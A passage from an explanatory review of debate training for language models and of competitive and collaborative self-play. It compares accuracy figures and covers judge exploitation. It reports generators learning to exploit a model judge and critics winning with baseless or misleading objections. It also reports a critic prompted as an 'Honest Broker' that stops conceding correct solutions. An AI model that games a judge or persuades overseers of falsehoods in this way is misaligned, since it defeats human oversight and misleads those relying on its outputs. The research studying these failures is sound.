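| Debate | 74.7% | 73.7% | 4 |
| RLVR | 77.3% | 75.9% | 1 |

Kenton and colleagues treat RLVR as an approximate upper limit and calculate how much of the distance from solo RLAIF to RLVR debate covers. Using unrounded figures,

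(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This two-percentage-point gain is the "45% performance gap recovered" in the abstract. The 45% figure sounds more impressive, and it depends heavily on the single RLVR run. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower.

The researchers also calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has a higher peak than solo RLAIF, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs also differ in the prompt or the length allowed for critiques, while the solo runs differ only in random seed. However, the results varied about equally within the two groups.

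A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they may not achieve the baseline's peak of 72.6%. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and continuing to the end would have lost little accuracy. If both methods are trained for too long, debate's lead is larger than two points.

To see whether the players' strategies had also settled, Kenton and colleagues matched generators against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The generator stopped improving against a fixed critic about 40% of the way through training, and the critic stopped improving at about 25%. They saw no clear sign of the cycles that can in theory occur in zero-sum games, but they compared only versions close together in training, so they could have missed a slow cycle.

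Differences in training settings also weaken the comparison. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers used a quarter of the solo learning rate, which is the size of the steps by which training changes the weights. Only about half of each batch trained the generator. Both changes slow learning, which could delay judge exploitation even if the critic contributed nothing. The lower learning rate might also raise the peak. A solo run with the same learning rate and number of solutions per batch would show how much of the advantage comes from the critic.

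Kenton and colleagues do not know why debate levels off below RLVR. One possible reason is the rule that the judge must decide whether the final answer is correct, whatever the quality of the reasoning. If the critic finds a real mistake in the fifth line of a solution, the final answer may still be right, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself. This removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, since checking the disputed step is no longer enough.

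### Which parts of the debate matter?

In preliminary side experiments, Kenton and colleagues tested what the critic contributes by replacing it with a fixed model during training. These runs did no better than solo RLAIF, and some did worse. The researchers conclude that the critic must learn alongside the generator, which would support the argument for an adaptive opponent.

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, found little benefit from a stronger critic. It imitated training by selecting among outputs without changing any weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every combination. Choosing one solution at random gives each a 2% chance of selection. If the generator instead draws ten at random and keeps the one the judge rates highest, the judge's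 top-rated solution of the 50 has an 18% chance. The same method can strengthen the critic by favouring the critiques that most reduce the judge's confidence.

The main experiment used 28 questions about programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Solutions selected with the help of a critic were generally more accurate than those selected using the judge's opinion alone. But choosing the most damaging critiques instead of random ones made no measurable difference, though the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small effect.

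These findings may be compatible. Arcadia Alignment selects solutions separately for each question, so its method can't reinforce a habit that works across many questions. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't be used to study generalisation across questions. In training, a generator that faces the same fixed critic thousands of times could learn what the critic always misses and exploit it on every problem. An adaptive critic would matter most in that situation, but Kenton and colleagues' evidence for an adaptive critic comes only from preliminary runs.

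Kenton and colleagues also tested whether comparison alone is enough by showing the judge two independent solutions to the same problem and rewarding the one it preferred. The generator exploited the judge even faster than in the solo baseline, because the judge's preference depended on more than correctness. Arnesen and colleagues had found that reading two cases side by side helped a judge, but their consultants had not been trained against such comparisons. A format that helps a judge assess existing arguments may stop helping once a model learns to win under it.

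Having the generator divide its solution into short numbered steps didn't help either. Accuracy peaked lower than in the solo baseline and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the formatting rules diverted some of the model's effort from the mathematics.

The critic could exploit the judge too, so adding one didn't automatically prevent exploitation. In early runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate and the generator's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalised longer ones. They think exploitation is probably the default result of debate training without such restrictions. The limits kept training stable, but they may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Since a 2.5 Flash-class critic already needed tight limits, the method may need further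 adjustment for a more capable one.

Whether a rebuttal helped depended on the judge. With the standard judge, letting the generator reply to the critic made no difference. The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The solo generator quickly exploited this judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in MCC, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the generator was nearly as accurate as in ordinary debate with the standard judge.

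This supports the idea that a judge who can't solve the problem benefits more from hearing the debate. But adding the rebuttal also cut the share of training spent on the original solution from about half to a third, which could itself have slowed exploitation. With the weakened judge, many of the critic's objections were baseless, and the rebuttals relied partly on pressure instead of mathematics. Kenton and colleagues call the benefit a tentative positive sign.

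### Rewards that override instructions

The critic's standard prompt assigned it the role of "Honest Broker", with a duty to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often confirmed them, but each confirmation helped the generator win and so reduced the critic's reward. Late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, and it behaved like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against every solution.

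In another test, the generator was prompted to produce convincing solutions with wrong answers. Its accuracy began much lower than a normally prompted generator's, but it learned to ignore the instruction and reached a similar peak. This happened in both solo training and debate, presumably because it was easier to win the judge's approval by solving the problem than by hiding a mistake. In the solo runs, the generator still went on to exploit the judge.

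The results were less reassuring when the critic was also told to mislead the weakened judge. The critic kept making false objections, and training didn't correct this, but the generator's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates with ordinary prompts. Kenton and colleagues call all of these tests mild, because a prompt is easier to override than a dishonest habit learned in training.

Telling a debater to be honest therefore has little lasting effect if training rewards something else. The same is probably true of telling models to cooperate. Two models may start with instructions to look for the truth together, but if either gets more reward for persuading the judge, training can gradually change how they behave.

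### A small gap can come from learning to persuade

The reward gap between training problems and new ones was much smaller with a model judge than with RLVR, even without an opponent. However, RLVR still reached the highest accuracy. The gaps are hard to compare because the two kinds of reward measure different things.

In RLVR, reward matches accuracy except for formatting penalties, whereas a model judge bases reward on its own approval. If the judge approves 95% of a generator's solutions to training problems and 95% of its solutions to new ones, there is no reward gap, even if only 60% of the solutions to new problems are correct.

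Kenton and colleagues also trained on only a fifth of the training problems. RLVR's reward on those problems rose faster, but its accuracy on new problems was lower, which is typical of overfitting. Solo RLAIF also did worse on new problems, but its reward gap widened much less.

The researchers infer that learning to convince and exploit a judge generalises more easily than learning correct mathematics. If a judge has a systematic weakness, the same approach may earn reward on every problem, whereas a technique for counting arrangements doesn't help with geometry. A small reward gap can be a bad sign, because the model may have learned a trick that works on every problem. Even a few problems on which the judge is easy to exploit could teach the model a habit that it then uses on all the others. This is a hypothesis, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why the gap is larger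 for RLVR.

This is another reason to look at accuracy on new questions for DebateQD, where the competitive reward also produced a small gap without using the correct answers. It also makes judge exploitation more worrying than ordinary overfitting. A developer can detect memorised answers by testing the model on new questions, but an exploited judge will approve wrong answers to those as well.

### Better answers despite worse verdicts

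Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics. With a weak judge, debate produced more accurate solutions than solo training but less accurate ones than RLVR, as in the DeepMind experiment. But in a longer form of debate, with a rebuttal and a final statement from the critic, the judge's verdicts became much worse after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to win with unfounded objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, even though the generator's accuracy continued to rise.

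This is possible because the generator learns from differences between rewards for the same problem. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct. At first, the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones, so 86% of its verdicts are right. Later, the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones, and only 28% of its verdicts are right. A correct solution still earns more on average than an incorrect one, so training still favours solving the problem. But the difference in reward has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 8, so random variation can easily obscure it. If the difference disappeared, the rewards would no longer teach the generator to produce correct solutions.

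Differences between the experiments may explain why the judge held up better at DeepMind. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that could already solve most of their problems, which came from MATH, an older and easier collection. The model was also good at judging solutions before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which lowered its initial performance. The DeepMind model had more to learn, both as a generator and as a critic, and the team updated all of its weights.

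Critiques in the DeepMind experiment were limited to 150 words, while the 768-token limit allowed Wells and colleagues' critic several hundred. This difference alone could explain much of the contrast, since removing the length limit at DeepMind let the critic exploit the judge. Wells and colleagues also had the critic speak last in both of their formats, so the generator could never answer the critic's final objection. In the DeepMind debates with a rebuttal, the generator spoke last.

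Their main comparison used one random seed, and they had put more work into the debate prompts than the solo training prompts. When they replaced the weak judge with a copy of the untrained Qwen model, the differences between the methods largely disappeared, because this judge could already recognise nearly all correct solutions. Their results agree with DeepMind's that debate can improve answers under a weak judge, but do little to establish how much.

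Prover-estimator debate was meant to reduce the problem of flaws that can't be found, but an early attempt to train it failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and questions from QuALITY. A larger model labelled subclaims as true or false, and the estimator learned to bring its probabilities closer to those labels. Reinforcement learning rewarded the prover for finding subclaims where the estimator was wrong and for reaching correct answers. The models learned strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed little information.

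Guan and Hou attribute this to a fundamental mismatch between the theory's equilibrium and what gradient-based training can learn. They may be right, but such small models could also have failed because the task was too hard for them. Before training, the estimator sometimes didn't return a valid probability. The rewards also differed from those in the theory, where the estimator gains exactly what the prover loses and doesn't learn from correct labels. The experiment shows that a good equilibrium doesn't guarantee successful training, but larger models might not fail in the same way.

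### The missing cooperative comparison

Kenton et al., Wells et al. and Arnesen et al. all compare debate with models that work alone, so none of them tests competition against cooperation. Debate may have done better because the critic was an opponent, or simply because a second model examined the solution. A partner trained to help the generator correct its mistakes might have produced an equal or larger gain, but might also have helped the generator exploit the judge.

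One of the DeepMind side experiments comes close to testing a cooperative critic. The researchers froze the generator and trained only the critic, using the answer key. In one version, they rewarded the critic for deciding correctly whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate without training helps when the critic is better than the judge at this task.

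In the other version, the critic earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict, as it would under a shared truth reward, but its reward rose only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely. The critic also had a harder task than in a normal debate, because it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack incorrect ones.

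Because the generator was frozen, the experiment couldn't show whether such a critic leads to better solutions. The critic might help less at first because it learns slowly. But it would have no reason to attack correct solutions, so the generator would lose less reward when it is right. To find out which effect matters more, researchers could train the same generator with each kind of critic, using the same judge, length limits and learning rate. They should also give the generator the same access to the answer key in both conditions, or compare both with RLVR, because an advantage for cooperation might otherwise come only from the answer key.

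## Do skills learned by competing or collaborating carry over to other tasks?

The DeepMind researchers trained and tested their model on the same kind of mathematics problem, so their results don't measure transfer. Other researchers do test for transfer. In competitive studies, they train models to play simple games against themselves, then test them on mathematics and science. In collaborative studies, they train models to discuss questions as a team, then test them on questions from a different field.

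The rules determine the winner in these games, as in Go, and none of the studies trains debaters in front of a judge. They can therefore show whether an opponent that keeps improving makes a model reason better when the reward is reliable. The benefit could be smaller with a fallible judge.

### Learning mathematics from simple games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a very small version of poker, and a negotiation over resources. One model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. The winner gets a reward of 1, the loser gets −1, and both players get 0 for a draw. The model sees no mathematics problems during this training.

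Kuhn poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. A player may then bet another chip, and the opponent must match the bet or fold. A player with the jack can't win if the cards are shown, so matching a bet always loses two chips, while folding loses one. The trained model often works this out by comparing the expected value of each option. This habit could also help with mathematics.

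The same model plays both sides, so the training method has to correct for the advantage of moving first. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns −1, and the first player wins 60% of games and loses 40%. The first player's average reward is then 0.2, and the second player's is −0.2. The method subtracts each player's average from their reward, so a win counts as 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second, and a loss counts as −1.2 for the first and −0.8 for the second. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its explanations shrank from about 2,000 characters per move to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

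The table shows average scores on eight tests. Six cover mathematics, one covers graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), and one covers many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro). In the imitation condition, the model learned to copy 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
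| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play had the highest average for every model. But for the two Qwen models, imitation alone produced more than half of the improvement, so some of the benefit comes from the content of the games and doesn't require the model to compete. The rest may not be due to competition either, because a model in self-play learns from the results of its own moves instead of from another model's text, and cooperating models can also learn from the results of their actions.

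Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions, to see which kinds had carried over from the games to mathematics. Late in training, their model divided problems into cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

The same patterns appear in both settings, but these rates don't measure whether the patterns led to correct answers. In the paper's expected-value example, the model needs the average product of two numbers taken from a list without repetition, and it wrongly multiplies their separate averages. If the list contains only 1 and −1, both averages are 0, but the product is always −1. The model carried over the form of the calculation without checking that it applied.

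### Opponents that improve with the model

If competition helps because the opponent adapts, a fixed opponent should help less. Liu and colleagues tested this by training models against an opponent that moved at random and against two fixed language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Training against the random opponent collapsed. Against the fixed language models, performance improved at first and then levelled off, and gains on the reasoning tests were smaller than those from self-play.

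The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% at step 16 to 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. In self-play, its win rate against the version from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 53%. The researchers interpret the rising win rate as a sign that the model learned to exploit a fixed opponent's weaknesses. But the win rate would also rise if the model were getting better at the games, so the reasoning tests are better evidence for their interpretation.

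A fixed opponent also changes how much a model can learn from each game. If the model loses every game, its average reward is −1. Subtracting this average leaves 0 for every game, so the model cannot tell better moves from worse ones. This may explain the slow start against Gemini, but not why progress stopped later. If we ignore draws, a win rate of *p* gives a reward variance of 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 at 50% and still 0.94 at 62.5%, so the outcomes of the later games remained informative.

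The comparison therefore supports training against an opponent that learns, at least in these games. It doesn't show that the other player must be an opponent, because a partner that learns could also keep the task at a suitable difficulty.

### Reasoning that works in only one game

A model can win games by learning facts and habits that are useless elsewhere. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin et al., 2026) gives the example of a poker player that learns "King beats Queen". Another player might win the same game by listing the possible cases and calculating expected values, which could help with other problems. Both players would receive the same reward for winning.

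Their method uses the same three games but adjusts the reward with two scores from GPT-4. The first, *φ*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is. The second, *ψ*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent over the game. If *A* is the game reward after subtracting the average for that seat, the adjusted reward is

*A* × *φ* + 0.2 × *ψ*.

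Suppose *A* is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and *ψ* is 0. A player with very abstract reasoning (*φ* = 1) gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A player that relies entirely on game-specific rules (*φ* = 0) gets 0 either way. Over equal numbers of wins and losses, both average 0. So *φ* makes the model learn more from games with abstract reasoning, whether it won or lost them, but doesn't directly reward abstraction. Only *ψ* rewards a style of reasoning regardless of the result.

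This training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 10% to 20%, and its score on AMC-23, another mathematics competition, from 50% to 60%. On programming problems, which the games didn't cover, the trained model scored 77.9%, about 10 points higher than the untrained model.

Feng and colleagues also reran the earlier self-play method with its official code. The resulting model scored 45% on AMC-23, below the untrained model's 50%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. On Minerva Math, a set of technical problems, the two groups reported similar final scores, 42.3% and 42.6%. AMC-23 has only 40 questions, so the drop is two questions, and the AIME gain is three questions out of 30. Both tests are too small to show reliably whether either method helps.

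The experiment also provides limited support for the theory behind it. Removing *ψ* lowered the AIME score by two questions and the AMC score by three, but the researchers don't report a version without *φ*, the score meant to identify transferable reasoning. Claude's and Gemini's scores mostly matched GPT-4's, and human annotators also rated the trained model's reasoning as more abstract. This shows that the style was recognisable, but a model can learn to sound abstract without reasoning more abstractly. The method also loses some of the reliability that made games attractive, because it adds a model's rating to the game result.

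### More games, but mostly imitation

Three games may be too few to encourage general habits. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 more, for a total of 29 families of games with 336 variants. Errors in a game's code can make its results unreliable, so a second model wrote each game from the same description without seeing the first version, and the researchers rejected any game whose two versions gave different results.

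Training had two stages. First, Qwen3-32B played the games against itself, and a student model learned to imitate it. Then the student played against itself and learned from the results. With Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, the average score on 13 reasoning tests rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after imitation and to 64.9% after self-play. The imitation stage, in which the student was not rewarded for winning, therefore produced 17 of the 19.4 points gained.

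Self-play added 2.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.9 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.3 for GLM-4-9B. These gains are much smaller than those Liu and colleagues reported for models that started without imitation. The tests differ, but a likely reason is that these models had already learned through imitation much of what they would have learned through self-play.

Imitation was also useful without games. Li and colleagues gave the same teacher ordinary reasoning problems and had students learn from the same amount of text:

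| What the teacher worked on | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Mistral-Nemo | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained student) | 45.5% | 53.5% | 43.1% | 54.3% |
| Ordinary reasoning problems | 60.8% | 67.2% | 53.7% | 61.8% |
| The three original games | 60.6% | 68.4% | 42.7% | 62.7% |
| The larger collection of games | 62.5% | 70.3% | 47.9% | 65.1% |

Training on the larger collection of games gave the best results for three of the four student models, but its lead over training on ordinary problems was only about two or three points. The fourth, Mistral-Nemo, did 5.8 points better with ordinary problems. Games have a practical advantage because they needed no answer labels, while the ordinary problems came from eight datasets with known answers.

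Training on games improved mathematics scores more than training on ordinary problems did, even though 43% of those problems came from mathematics competitions. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 45.7% on mathematics tests after training on the larger collection of games and 40.6% after training on ordinary problems. Many of the new games require arithmetic to work out hands and scores, so the teacher's explanations contained calculations. A wider variety of games also helped. With the number of games played held constant, the average over all 13 tests rose from 59.1% with four families of games to 63.5% with 23.

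Self-play training wasn't always stable, even with a reliable reward. With the method Liu and colleagues used to correct for the seats, performance on the larger collection peaked early, usually within the first 40 steps, then fell well below its starting point for most of the run. Li and colleagues got better results by estimating the expected reward from similar games as well as the game being played, since no single variant came up often enough to rely on alone.

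### A team can improve when its members don't

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trained models to collaborate in multi-agent discussions over several turns, with the majority vote as the team's final answer. The researchers also trained a separate model, the verifier, on known answers to estimate the probability that each answer is correct.

A model's reward depends on the verifier's score for its current answer and on the whole team's scores in later turns. Suppose there are two turns that count equally, a model's first answer scores 0.4, and the two models' next answers score 0.9 and 0.7. The second-turn average is 0.8, so the reward for the first answer is (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6. A model can therefore be rewarded for a mediocre answer that helps its partner.

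Park and colleagues trained teams of small Phi-3 models on either GSM8K or ANLI and tested them on the other dataset. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. In ANLI, models must decide whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither.

| Trained on → tested on | Team | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI → GSM8K | Untrained | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
| ANLI → GSM8K | Trained | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
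| GSM8K → ANLI | Untrained | 48.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| GSM8K → ANLI | Trained | 48.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

By the third turn, the trained teams led the untrained teams by 8.0 points on one kind of question and 3.9 on the other, partly because the untrained teams got worse during the discussion. Compared with their own first answers, the trained teams improved by 4.3 and 2.5 points respectively. They had apparently learned something about discussion that helped with both kinds of question.

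Training did not improve the individual models' accuracy on questions from the dataset they had trained on when they had no discussion to read. Their accuracy was 60.4% and 61.1% on GSM8K, compared with 60.9% for the untrained model, and 45.8% and 45.3% on ANLI, compared with 45.1%. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that training improved collaboration rather than knowledge of the subject. A developer who wants to deploy a single model would therefore see no gain.

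One skill the models could learn, when to listen to the others, helps only in a discussion. In another experiment, the researchers added a bonus for moving to a correct answer that the majority already held, and a penalty for abandoning such an answer. The share of cases in which a model gave up a correct answer that the majority shared fell from 5.3% to 2.7%.

Park and colleagues also use a small mathematical model to explain why partners should train together. A team that collaborates enough earns each member a reward of 1, but until then a member earns more by working alone. Suppose working alone earns 0.6 and collaborating earns 0.4. In the simplest version, with two turns, a model should collaborate if its partner does so with a probability *π* such that

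(1 − 0.6) × *π* ≥ 0.6 − 0.4,

which means at least half of the time. A model that trains with an uncooperative fixed partner therefore learns to work alone. In simulations of longer games, partners that learned together collaborated much more than a model with a fixed partner.

This resembles the results with fixed opponents in games, as does the comparison with imitation. When Park and colleagues trained models to copy 1,280 of the best discussions, accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 11 points in the second and third turns, while reinforcement learning improved it. Models can benefit from learning alongside another model and from their own results without competing.

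### Learning from the majority after a discussion

Samanta and colleagues trained models on the majority's reasoning after a discussion, and the improvements remained when a model answered alone. Their best training methods compared majority and minority responses and made the model more likely to produce text like the majority's. One such method raised the accuracy of a single 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 22.9% to 46.0% on problems from MATH, a dataset that Wells and colleagues also used. A team of three copies of the model improved from 32.8% to 59.7%.

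To test whether the discussion itself helped, the researchers repeated the training using the majority of three independent answers instead. This raised the accuracy of single models on MATH by only 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model, compared with 6.9 to 17.1 points for training with discussion. Training with discussion also produced the larger gain for all four models on GSM8K, so the discussion added something beyond a vote among independent answers.

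However, the Llama model didn't always need to see the discussion during training. When the researchers trained it on the revised solutions but removed the other models' answers from its prompt, it scored 49.9% alone on MATH. When they kept those answers in, it scored 46.4% alone but did better in a team. Learning to use a partner's answers and learning to solve problems independently may require different training.

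The researchers then trained two smaller models on three mathematics datasets together and tested them on other subjects. The table shows the accuracy of single models before and after training.

| Test | Qwen, 2 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 48.3% → 76.0% | 71.3% → 78.4% | Not applicable |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.5% → 16.8% | 0.7% → 11.4% | 25% |
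| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 3.8% → 63.4% | 53.0% → 64.0% | 20% |

The abstract presents the 16.3-point gain on GPQA as evidence of strong generalisation, but both models remained below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Guessing on every question should also give a score above 0.5%, so the untrained models must often have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read.

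The researchers limited responses to 256 tokens, which probably cut off many answers. In the GSM8K discussions, training cut the share of the Qwen model's responses without a readable answer from 13.8% to 0.6%. The same improvement could explain much of the model's 60-point gain on CommonsenseQA, since practising mathematics is unlikely to have taught it that many everyday facts.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to separate the effect of avoiding errors from the effect of finishing within the token limit. Two cyclists start 45 miles apart and ride towards each other at 18 and 12 miles per hour. The untrained model sets up the wrong equation, finds that they meet immediately, starts again and runs out of tokens. The trained model divides 45 by 30 and finishes within the limit, correctly answering that they meet 27 miles from the first city.

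Samanta and colleagues report that the improvements persisted with a limit of 2,048 tokens and without the compressed weights used in the main experiments. They conclude that most of the gain came from better reasoning rather than formatting. That is plausible for the mathematics tests, but the GPQA scores don't support it.

The comparison with correct labels is also difficult to interpret. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 45.1% on MATH after training on correct labels, slightly less than after training on the majority's answers, even though only 68% of majority responses were correct in a sample across several models and datasets. Majority answers may therefore be a useful substitute when developers have no answer key. But much of the gain could also have come from something both kinds of label favour, such as responses that reach an answer at all.

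### Format, length and uninformative rewards

Similar explanations may apply to the games. Liu and colleagues found large gains for the three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, but gains of only 2.0 and 1.4 points for the two models that had further training. The DeepSeek model already scored 60.4%, so it had less room to improve. That doesn't explain the small gain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which started at 23.9%.

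Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the untrained base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games and 21.5% of its Kuhn poker games, while random play won 24.5% and 31.3%. The base model probably lost many games because it didn't state a valid move. After self-play on three games, it won an average of 59.5% across six games, close to the 57.6% won by an instruction-tuned model. The gap was wider on the three games that were new to the self-play model, which won 71.8% of them compared with 66.1% for the instruction-tuned model. Self-play may therefore have taught some general skill at games, but much of the improvement over the base model could come from learning to respond properly.

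Octothinker's largest gain was on MMLU-Pro, from 30.8% to 49.3%. The test covers many academic subjects, and playing poker teaches none of them. The model must have become better at retrieving many answers it had already learned, or at stating them in the required form. This transfer is useful, but it's different from learning to reason.

Li and colleagues tested the role of format by training a student to imitate the teacher's moves in the correct format, without the reasoning. The average for Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 45.5% to 28.8%, so learning the format alone was not enough. But this student also learned to answer without reasoning first, which would harm its performance on mathematics whatever the format. A better control would teach the format with reasoning that contains nothing useful about games or mathematics.

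The speed of learning suggests that the model already had much of the ability. With all 29 families of games, most of the benefit came from the first 1,000 or so recorded examples of the teacher's play, and more examples added almost nothing. A model can quickly learn to write longer, more careful solutions, but so few examples are unlikely to have taught it many new mathematical methods.

Reinforcement learning can also raise scores when the reward has little to do with the quality of the answer. Liu and colleagues cite work by Shao and colleagues on such spurious rewards, which may just strengthen habits a base model already has. For example, if a model solves problems better when it writes out its steps, almost any training that makes it write them out more often could improve its score.

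The researchers treat their random opponent as a check on whether random rewards alone could improve the model, because playing against it gave partly random rewards and didn't improve the model. But the random opponent also made the games easier and changed the positions the model encountered. A more direct test would keep self-play the same but choose the winner by coin flip. If the model still improved at mathematics, the competition could not be responsible. The researchers report no such run. Collaborative training needs an equivalent control, with rewards unrelated to the answers.

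### What these studies hold constant

| Study | What the model learns from | Main comparison | Who improved on unseen tasks | Why it doesn't isolate competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Winning games | Imitation; fixed opponents | The single model | Changes the source of the text or the difficulty of the games |
| Feng and colleagues | Winning, adjusted by GPT-4's scores | Winning alone | The single model | Both conditions are competitive |
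| Li and colleagues | Imitation, then winning | Other material from the same teacher; different games | The single model | The main comparison changes the data and has no reward for winning |
| Park and colleagues | The verifier's scores for the team | An untrained team | Only the team | Compares cooperation with no training |
| Samanta and colleagues | The majority's reasoning after discussion | Independent votes; correct labels | The single model | No condition has an opponent |

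None of these studies keeps the model, data and computing power the same while changing only whether the models compete or cooperate. Comparing the sizes of the gains across studies can't replace such a test, because the studies use different models, tests and limits on answer length. For example, a 10-point gain for a model that initially formatted its answers poorly may reflect less improvement in reasoning than a 2-point gain for a model that already followed instructions.

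The negotiation game would suit the missing comparison between competitive and cooperative training. Its players value the resources differently, so a trade can benefit both, but the current rules allow only one winner. A researcher could train one copy of a model to gain more than the other player and another to increase the players' combined gain. Both copies would start with the same weights and play under the same rules for the same number of steps. A third copy could receive random rewards. Testing each copy alone on mathematics, with enough space to finish its answers, would then show whether the incentive affected transfer.

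## How much of the gain comes from extra sampling?

A model answering a question alone gets one attempt, while three models discussing it may produce nine answers. Some of the benefit of adding models may therefore come from having more answers to choose from, whether the models compete, cooperate or work independently. Researchers have mostly tested this on multi-agent discussion, which needs no training and is easy to compare with independent answers.

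### Copies that revise their answers

The best-known evidence for discussion comes from Yilun Du and colleagues, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They gave each question to three copies of ChatGPT. Each copy answered alone, then read the other two answers and updated its own. After two rounds, the copies usually agreed.

In one of their examples, two copies are given a problem about a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The second copy correctly finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. The first arrives at 225 by trial and error. After reading both solutions, it corrects the number of rubies but subtracts 35 from the emeralds, which gives 560. In the next round it accepts 595.

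On 100 problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset, a single copy was right 77% of the time and a majority vote of three copies without discussion was right 81% of the time; with discussion, accuracy was 85%. On arithmetic expressions, the figures were 67%, 69% and 82%. Discussion also raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 64% to 71%, but that test had no voting baseline.

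Du and colleagues also found cases in which every first answer was wrong, so a vote between them could not have produced the right one, but the discussion did. In one, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute when her computer restarts 40% of the way through. The restart takes 20 minutes, and she then has to begin the download again. The first answers from ChatGPT and Google's Bard both leave out the need to download the whole file again. After receiving Bard's answer, ChatGPT corrects this and gets 160 minutes.

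This evidence is about multi-agent discussion, which has no winner and here involves no training. Du and colleagues contrast their method with the proposal by Irving and colleagues, in which people judge the arguments. Even if discussion improves answers as much as Du and colleagues report, that doesn't show that training models to win arguments would do the same.

### What a vote can do by itself

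The simplest rival explanation is that several answers are better than one. In self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model solves the same problem several times independently, and the most common answer becomes the final one.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and we take three independent answers. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³ = 34.3%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine answers, this rises to 90.1%, even though the model hasn't read any of its other answers or had any further training.

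Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain from voting. Suppose each answer has a 70% chance of being right, but the copies all give the same answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the other half. A majority of three is then right 70% of the time on the first half and 78.4% on the second, or 74.2% overall, and adding more votes could not raise this above 85%. If the model usually gets a question wrong, voting lowers accuracy. When independent answers are each right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of nine 26.7%.

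*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) shows how much the gain from extra sampling varies between subjects. On medical questions, a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B was right 78.7% of the time. If errors were independent, a majority of five copies would have been right about 93% of the time, but the actual vote reached only 79.4%. On arithmetic, five votes raised accuracy from 81.4% to 99.0%, above the 95% predicted by the same calculation. This is probably because wrong sums rarely match, so two correct answers out of five can win.

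### Comparisons with equal numbers of answers

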